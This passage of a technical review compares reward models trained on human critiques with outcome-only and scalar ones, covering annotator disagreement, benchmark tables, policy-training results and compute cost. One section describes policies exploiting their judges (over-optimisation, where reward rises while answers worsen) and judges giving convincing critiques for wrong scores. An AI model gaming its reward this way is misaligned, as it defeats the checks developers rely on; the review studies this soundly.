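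By this test, 37.6% of the items had at least one error. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. It also raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the explanations that most of the other annotators accepted, but some of this further increase is automatic, because removing labels that other annotators reject leaves less to disagree about.

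Annotators can also be too hard on themselves. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction and later rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. The second round also took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first, but *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes how data from the two rounds can also be used to estimate how difficult each item is and how consistently individual annotators differ.

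A second round could work for preference pairs too. An annotator who thought grapes were harmless would probably withdraw their vote after reading that grapes are poisonous, while one who wanted a shorter answer would probably keep theirs.

### Replacing many votes with a few explanations

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, tested whether a few explanations could help a language model predict how a large group would vote. They took 341 VariErr items with four explanations each and compared two models' predictions with the votes of 100 people. In one version, the model read a single explanation at a time and the researchers averaged its predictions, as in the formula for combining viewpoints with equal weights. The table gives the KL divergence from the human votes, which is 0 for a perfect match:

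| What the model received | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.434 | 0.231 |
| Explanations, one at a time | 0.310 | 0.226 |
| Explanations with labels, one at a time | 0.217 | 0.214 |
| Explanations with labels, all at once | 0.305 | 0.212 |

Explanations and labels together halved Mixtral's divergence but made little difference to Llama 3, which started much closer to the human votes. Without explanations, Mixtral did worse than a uniform guess, which scores 0.364. The comparison has no version with labels alone, so it doesn't show how much of the additional gain in the third row depends on the explanations.

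A closer match didn't always produce better training data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on Mixtral's best predictions, and it reached an F1 score of 0.517 on new items. It reached 0.559 when trained on the four VariErr annotators' labels, and 0.578 when trained on Llama 3's predictions from the same kind of input.

A model may be able to write the explanations. In *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024), model-written explanations worked about as well as human ones when a few human labels guided which ones were used. But having a model explain before it predicts can make its predictions less accurate. Jiang and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3 to predict every label that a substantial share of annotators had chosen. It got the full set right 25.3% of the time when it answered directly and 19.9% when it wrote explanations first. Their model is old, so this result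 may not hold for current judges.

Few of these ideas have reached preference data:

| Method | Tried on preference data | Uses annotators' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a distribution of votes | yes, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 | no |
| Conditioning on a user or extra context | yes, with simulated disagreements | no |
| Averaging over several explanations | no, only language inference | yes |
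| Having annotators review all the explanations | no, only language inference | yes |

Community Alignment suggests using its explanations in preference training but doesn't test this. The dataset would also allow a better version of Chen and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could give one judge four annotators' choices and explanations for a prompt, give another judge only the choices, and compare how well each predicts the remaining annotators' votes. With ten annotators per prompt, only six votes would remain to predict, so researchers would need to average over many prompts.

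### Merging annotators into one reference

Critique-trained judges mostly learn from a single verdict and set of reasons. Lai and colleagues justify R-Align's merged references by arguing that the logic behind good preference data is "sufficiently objective". Wang and colleagues at the Qwen team kept only the creative-writing examples on which all three annotators agreed.

There are good reasons to aggregate annotators' judgments. VariErr suggests that many disagreements include a mistake that the annotator would later withdraw. Small groups can also exaggerate disagreement. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen annotators will still split two to one 48% of the time, so it would be wrong to treat every such split as a conflict of values. A policy also usually has to give one answer. Finally, comparing a judge's critique with one reference takes less work than comparing it with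 three.

But merging can treat a difference in priorities as if one side were wrong. Suppose two annotators prefer A because it mentions a vet, and a third prefers the short correct answer. If the merged reference follows the majority, R-Align gives zero reward to every critique that favors the short answer, however well reasoned. Mixtral's predictions were also closer to the human votes when it processed the explanations one at a time, which suggests that keeping them separate can be better.

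Removing examples that annotators disagree on creates a different problem. Creative writing depends heavily on taste, and the Qwen team's filter discarded 41% of the examples, so the test can't measure how a judge handles the stories that divide readers. Some of these stories also get through the filter. If readers are evenly divided between two stories, three annotators will still all agree a quarter of the time, and their shared verdict will look like a clear preference. HelpSteer3 has a similar gap because NVIDIA's filter removed pairs with widely spread judgements before Lai and colleagues merged the comments. Before any such filtering, 15% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 had strong preferences on both sides.

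Developers could remove the reasons that fail a second review, merge those that express the same viewpoint, and keep a separate reference for each remaining viewpoint. They could then reward a judge for matching any of these references. However, the judge might learn to argue for whichever viewpoint is easiest to defend, so they would also need to reward it for predicting how many people hold each one.

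## Do critique-trained reward models beat scalar ones?

Papers on critiques often merge three separate comparisons:

- *A critique against no critique.* Researchers take one model and compare its accuracy with and without a critique to work from.
- *Human critiques against labels alone.* Both judges write critiques, but only one of them learns from human reasons. The other gets outcome-only training.
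- *A generative model against a scalar one.* One writes text and the other outputs a number, and they usually also differ in starting model, data and size.

A judge can gain from human critiques and still lose to a scalar model.

The evidence is clearest for the benefit of writing a critique. In the Critic-RM experiments, which kept the starting model and preference data fixed, adding critiques raised RewardBench accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 points, depending on the method.

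The evidence on human critiques is mixed. The Qwen team's two judges scored 6.1 and 4.3 points higher when training rewarded their reasons than with outcome-only training. But when Li and colleagues reran RM-NLHF on their own backbones and data, it scored 0.3 points above outcome-only training with a 4B model and 0.2 below with a 12B one. Their own method, EnGRICH, which rewards critiques that satisfy rubrics learned from human ones, led by 3.3 and 2.9 points. The Qwen team's reward also did not beat outcome-only training in this rerun. However, that reward needs a human critique for every pair, so Li and colleagues could train with it on only a fifth of the data.

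### Scalar and generative models on the same tests

Wang and colleagues, who developed RM-NLHF, tested their judges alongside scalar models that other teams had released. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the best scalar model at each size:

| Test | Skywork, scalar 8B | RM-NLHF, 7B | INF-ORM, scalar 70B | RM-NLHF, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.5 | 73.8 | 80.8 | 83.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 79.1 | 57.6 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
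| SCAN-HPD | 72.1 | 68.2 | 76.8 | 78.9 |
| HREF | 73.5 | 69.3 | 73.6 | 71.7 |
| LitBench | 65.9 | 65.8 | 71.4 | 74.9 |
| WQ-Arena | 57.4 | 54.2 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 53.2 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 61.8 |
| Mean | 68.7 | 63.4 | 71.8 | 73.0 |

The 7B judge's mean covers all seven tests, unlike the 64.8 printed in the paper.

At the smaller size, the scalar model scores 5.2 points higher than the judge, or 2.5 points higher without RewardBench 2. It also scores higher on HelpSteer3, although Skywork released it before that dataset existed and the judge trained on more than 36,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques.

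At the larger size, the judge leads the scalar model by 1.1 points with less than half as many parameters. However, its training data included pairs from HelpSteer3 and LitBench, which are both newer than INF-ORM. On the other five tests, the two are nearly tied, with the judge averaging 70.5 and the scalar model 70.1.

Wang and colleagues conclude that generative reward models benefit more from size than scalar ones. Their judge gains 9.5 points between 7B and 32B, while the best scalar model gains 3.2 between 8B and 70B. But the 7B and 32B models already differed by 14.6 points before training. Training added about 11 points to the smaller model and 6 to the larger, so the larger judge's advantage comes from its starting model. The scalar trend is also uncertain, because the models come from different teams and were trained on different data.

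### Backbone, data and size

The difference in starting models alone could explain the result at the smaller size. Skywork built its model on Llama 3.1 8B, while the 7B judge started from a Qwen model that had been specialised in mathematics and then trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In a shorter experiment, Wang and colleagues applied their method to a Llama 8B model that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 63.6, compared with 55.5 for the Qwen model under the same conditions. That 8-point difference is larger than the gap between the Skywork model and the judge.

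The training data overlap only partly. About 53,000 of the judge's 164,000 pairs come from Skywork's collection of 80,000. The rest include pairs on mathematics, code, safety and fiction, as well as data from HelpSteer3.

NVIDIA's comparison has a similar problem, because its scalar and generative reward models have different backbones. Wang and colleagues built the scalar models on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They tried to build a generative one on the same model, but this failed, so they switched to a 49B model that already reasoned before answering. The failure may mean that reinforcement learning on verdicts works only if the model can already reason well enough for some of its critiques to be useful.

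The gap between two ways of training a scalar model can depend on the base model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares Bradley–Terry training with regression on absolute ratings, using two versions of the same NVIDIA dataset. Regression wins by a large margin overall, but by much less with stronger base models. An advantage for critiques on one base model might also shrink on another.

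The Qwen team's results suggest where generative models have an advantage. Wang and colleagues list these accuracies on the four parts of RM-Bench:

| Reward model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, scalar 27B | 71.8 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 94.3 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only | 72.3 | 92.6 | 77.8 | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for reasons | 75.7 | 95.7 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 86.7 |

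Nearly all of the judges' lead is in maths and code, where a model can work through the problem before choosing. The judge trained only on outcomes already has 13 of the 16 points, so the reward for human reasons adds only about 3. The 13 points also include the effect of a newer backbone. Data matter too, since the 8B scalar model in the GRAM-R² paper scored 78.3 in maths, while Skywork's 8B model scored 60.6.

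Two studies described earlier come closest to isolating the effect of model type. The GRAM-R² paper found that an ordinary generative model beat a scalar one trained on the same labelled preferences by 3.2 points on RM-Bench and 2.5 on JudgeBench at 8B. Mahan and colleagues trained both kinds from the same Llama model. The scalar model did as well or better on in-distribution data, but far worse on out-of-distribution reasoning questions. This suggests that generative models transfer better to new reasoning problems, although the generative judge had much of this advantage before training.

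Neither study compares a scalar model with a judge trained on human critiques. Li and colleagues kept the backbone fixed across their training methods, but none of those methods produces a scalar model. A scalar baseline would be fairly easy to add to RM-NLHF. The second model that it uses for pairs without human critiques is already a copy of the judge's backbone, with an output layer that scores critiques with a single number. Wang and colleagues could train another copy on the same 164,000 preference pairs, without critiques.

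### Training policies with the judges

Reward models are mainly used to train policies. Four groups have compared policies trained with outcome-only judges to policies trained with judges that also learned from reasons. R-Align's reasons come partly from human comments and partly from Gemini.

| Judge rewarded for reasons | What the score measures | Outcome-only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
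| RM-NLHF, 7B | Head-to-head wins on Arena-Hard v2 | 39.4 | 52.3 |
| Rationale Consistency, 30B | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| R-Align, 8B | Average of eight benchmarks | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| R-Align, 14B | Average of eight benchmarks | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| RM-NLHF, rerun at 12B | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 19.2 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH, 12B | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 19.2 | 21.4 |

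The policy trained with reasons wins in every row, but some of the differences are small. Scores aren't comparable across rows because the policies and opponents differ.

In the RM-NLHF experiment, both policies started from the same 7B model and trained for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 prompts. Four language models then compared their answers, and 8.3% of the comparisons were ties. The RM-NLHF policy led by 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and by 17 with GPT-5.1, but by only 5 to 6 with Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5. The benchmark has 750 prompts, so a margin of 5 or 6 points could be due to chance. The RM-NLHF policy also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers can't explain its wins.

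On hard prompts, the 95% intervals for the Qwen team's policies overlap, at 17.5 to 20.9 for the policy trained with the outcome-only judge and 19.6 to 23.4 for the one trained with the judge rewarded for its reasons. On creative writing, the intervals are far apart. The team suggests that writing prompts contain many requirements, such as word limits and required story elements, and that a policy can more easily score well without meeting them when the judge was trained only on verdicts. This is plausible, but the team doesn't report how often each policy broke such requirements.

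R-Align's averages combine larger gains with some losses. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with PPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A judge compared each of Qwen's answers with a fixed reference answer from another model. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and an answer much longer than the reference counted as a loss.

| Judge used as the reward | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | WildBench | Arena-Hard v2 | Average of all eight |
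|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the initial policy) | 67.6 | 50.8 | 32.0 | 72.8 | 26.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 64.8 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 79.4 | 46.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 58.3 | 47.4 | 30.3 | 84.3 | 53.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 64.2 | 51.5 | 26.9 | 89.2 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

Outcome-only training made the 8B judge more accurate on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it ended up slightly worse on average than the policy trained with the untrained judge. R-Align reversed this and preserved more of the policy's ability in mathematics and code. However, its 5.9-point lead on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow exact instructions, the R-Align policy scored lowest, 5.1 points below its score before training.

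Li and colleagues provide the only independent test of the earlier methods. They used 12B judges to train a 4B policy for 100 steps. RM-NLHF beat outcome-only training by 0.5 points on creative writing and trailed it by 0.1 on AlpacaEval 2. The Qwen team's reward, again with a fifth of the data, did slightly worse than outcome-only training on all three benchmarks. EnGRICH scored highest on all three. On IFEval it reached 87.1%, compared with 84.8% for the initial policy and 83.7% for outcome-only training. Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and they probably tuned EnGRICH more carefully than the methods they reran.

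These experiments support training judges on reasons, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. None of them includes a scalar model, so they don't show whether the resulting judges train better policies than scalar models do. In the earlier checklist study, which did include one, the policy trained with Skywork's scalar model won on AlpacaEval.

### Do better reasons predict a better policy?

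Lai and colleagues argue that a judge's reasons predict how well it will train a policy, while its accuracy barely does. They measure fidelity, the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. Across seven judges, they then correlate each measure with the average score of the policy trained with that judge:

| Benchmark | Label accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
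| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.963 |

The contrast looks strong, but it rests on only seven judges. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval for the HelpSteer3 correlation would run from about −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and from 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity. They aren't independent, because six are versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, three of each.

The seventh, the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model (RRM-32B), has a large influence on the result. Its accuracy is typical of the group, but it has the lowest fidelity and produced a very poor policy. Without it, the HelpSteer3 correlations recalculated from the published scores are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Leaving out the two R-Align judges as well reverses the order, to about 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for fidelity. Four judges are too few to support the reversal, but the original contrast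 depends heavily on which judges Lai and colleagues included.

Comparing two of their judges gives better evidence than the correlation. The outcome-only and R-Align judges are both versions of Qwen3-8B trained on the same pairs, and their accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points on any of the three benchmarks. R-Align has higher fidelity on all three, including 47.8% against 40.4% on HelpSteer3, and the policy trained with it scored 2.1 points higher. Repeating both policy runs with several random seeds would show whether that difference is reliable.

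As Lai and colleagues point out, RewardBench 2 also found that accuracy on the benchmark predicted how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but often not how well it trains a policy. Hu and colleagues give different reasons for this gap in generative judges, saying that most only compare pairs and that their criteria are poorly optimised.

### When the policy exploits the judge

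A policy trained on a judge's verdicts becomes more likely to write answers the judge overrates. With enough training, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Writing a critique first might prevent this if it makes the judge check the content, but it doesn't do so reliably.

Lai and colleagues trained the same policy once with RRM-32B as the judge and once with an untrained Qwen3-14B. The two judges have nearly the same accuracy on all three benchmarks, and the policy's reward rose steadily under both. But the policy's benchmark average collapsed with RRM-32B, while it kept improving with Qwen3-14B.

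Of the two judges, RRM-32B more often gives unsound reasons for correct verdicts, and Lai and colleagues infer that the policy learned to exploit the cues behind those verdicts. The explanation is reasonable, but they don't examine what the failing policy wrote. The penalty for long answers makes padding an unlikely cause. The judges also differ in size and training, so one pair of runs can't establish that unsound reasons caused the collapse.

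Choosing among more candidates creates similar pressure without policy training. Wang and colleagues had their 7B judge and an outcome-only version pick the best of several programs for each problem in HumanEval+, a coding benchmark. The model that wrote the programs solved 77.1% of the problems without selection.

| Candidates per problem | Outcome-only judge | RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
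| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

With eight candidates, the outcome-only judge did slightly worse than random choice. Its score fell by only three or four of the 164 problems, which could be chance. But it gained nothing from the extra correct programs among the added candidates. On mathematics problems and Arena-Hard v2, both judges improved with more candidates, so the failure is specific to code.

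None of these tests shows whether critique-writing judges remain more reliable than scalar models when policies are trained against them. Testing this would require training policies against both kinds for the same length of time and tracking quality with a separate measure.

### Critiques that sound right

A judge that writes critiques can give a convincing reason for a wrong score, while a scalar model gives only the score. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge says both are factually correct and prefers A because it is better structured and more comprehensive. The annotator also preferred A, but because B contained historical errors, such as attributing the revolution mainly to the king's weakness. Someone who read only the judge's critique would think B's account was accurate.

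Acting on such critiques can make a response worse. Wang and colleagues had RM-NLHF select the two best responses to each problem, then had one of the two judges critique them. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a new response from the two, changing only what the critique called for.

| Responses | MATH500 | HumanEval+ | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF's choice from eight, unedited | 67.6% | 86.0% | 4.6% |
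| Edited with the outcome-only judge's critiques | 67.0% | 82.3% | 6.6% |
| Edited with RM-NLHF's critiques | 68.4% | 87.2% | 7.0% |

On code, the responses edited with the outcome-only judge's critiques solved six fewer problems than RM-NLHF's unedited choices. If the two selected responses came from the same eight candidates, which the paper doesn't specify, the critiques probably led the editor to break working programs. RM-NLHF's critiques led to two more solved problems, a gain too small to mean much. The higher scores on Arena-Hard v2 may come partly from Gemini, which writes much better than the 7B model that produced the original answers.

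Still, a scalar model can't guide a revision. Li and colleagues used two different models as editors and found that critiques from EnGRICH also led to larger improvements than those from other judges. Neither group tested whether wrong critiques mislead people.

### What a judgement costs

Most of the extra compute a generative reward model needs comes after training, because it writes a critique for every judgement. The judges that Li and colleagues built on Qwen3-4B write roughly 270 to 305 tokens per judgement, and training on human critiques hardly changes the length. Judges that reason at length can write far more, and RM-NLHF allows up to 8,192 tokens.

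Pairwise judges need additional comparisons when a policy trains with GRPO, which requires a score for each answer in a group. For eight answers to one prompt, with 300 tokens per judgement, the costs are roughly:

| Method | Judgements | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 8 | 0 |
| Generative model that scores answers singly | 8 | 2,400 |
| Pairwise judge, each answer against a fixed reference | 8 | 2,400 |
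| Pairwise judge, double-elimination tournament | 14 or 15 | 4,200 to 4,500 |
| Pairwise judge, every pair | 28 | 8,400 |

Judging each comparison in both orders, to cancel out a preference for the first or second answer, doubles the cost of the pairwise methods.

Wang and colleagues used the double-elimination tournament to train their policies. An answer drops out after two losses, so seven of the eight answers must lose twice before one remains. This takes about half as many comparisons as judging every pair, but an answer's rank can depend on which opponents it meets. Lai and colleagues' fixed reference needs fewer comparisons but gives only a win or a loss, so a group in which all eight answers win would give GRPO no training signal.

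Generative judges that score each answer on its own don't need a tournament of pairwise comparisons. *IRPM* (2026) trains such a judge from ordinary preference pairs by sampling one group of assessments for the preferred answer and another for the rejected one, then comparing scores across the two groups. Hu and colleagues' CE-RM also scores answers separately. They report that CE-RM, with only about 5,700 training examples, trains policies more effectively.

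Learning from human critiques also slows training. RM-NLHF's training steps take 26% longer than outcome-only ones at 7B and 17% longer at 32B, or 85% and 33% longer if scoring can't start until the judge finishes writing. Even the 26% increase at 7B adds about 430 GPU-hours over 1,200 steps on 32 GPUs. Developers spend this extra compute only once, but the judge has to write critiques for every policy they train with it.
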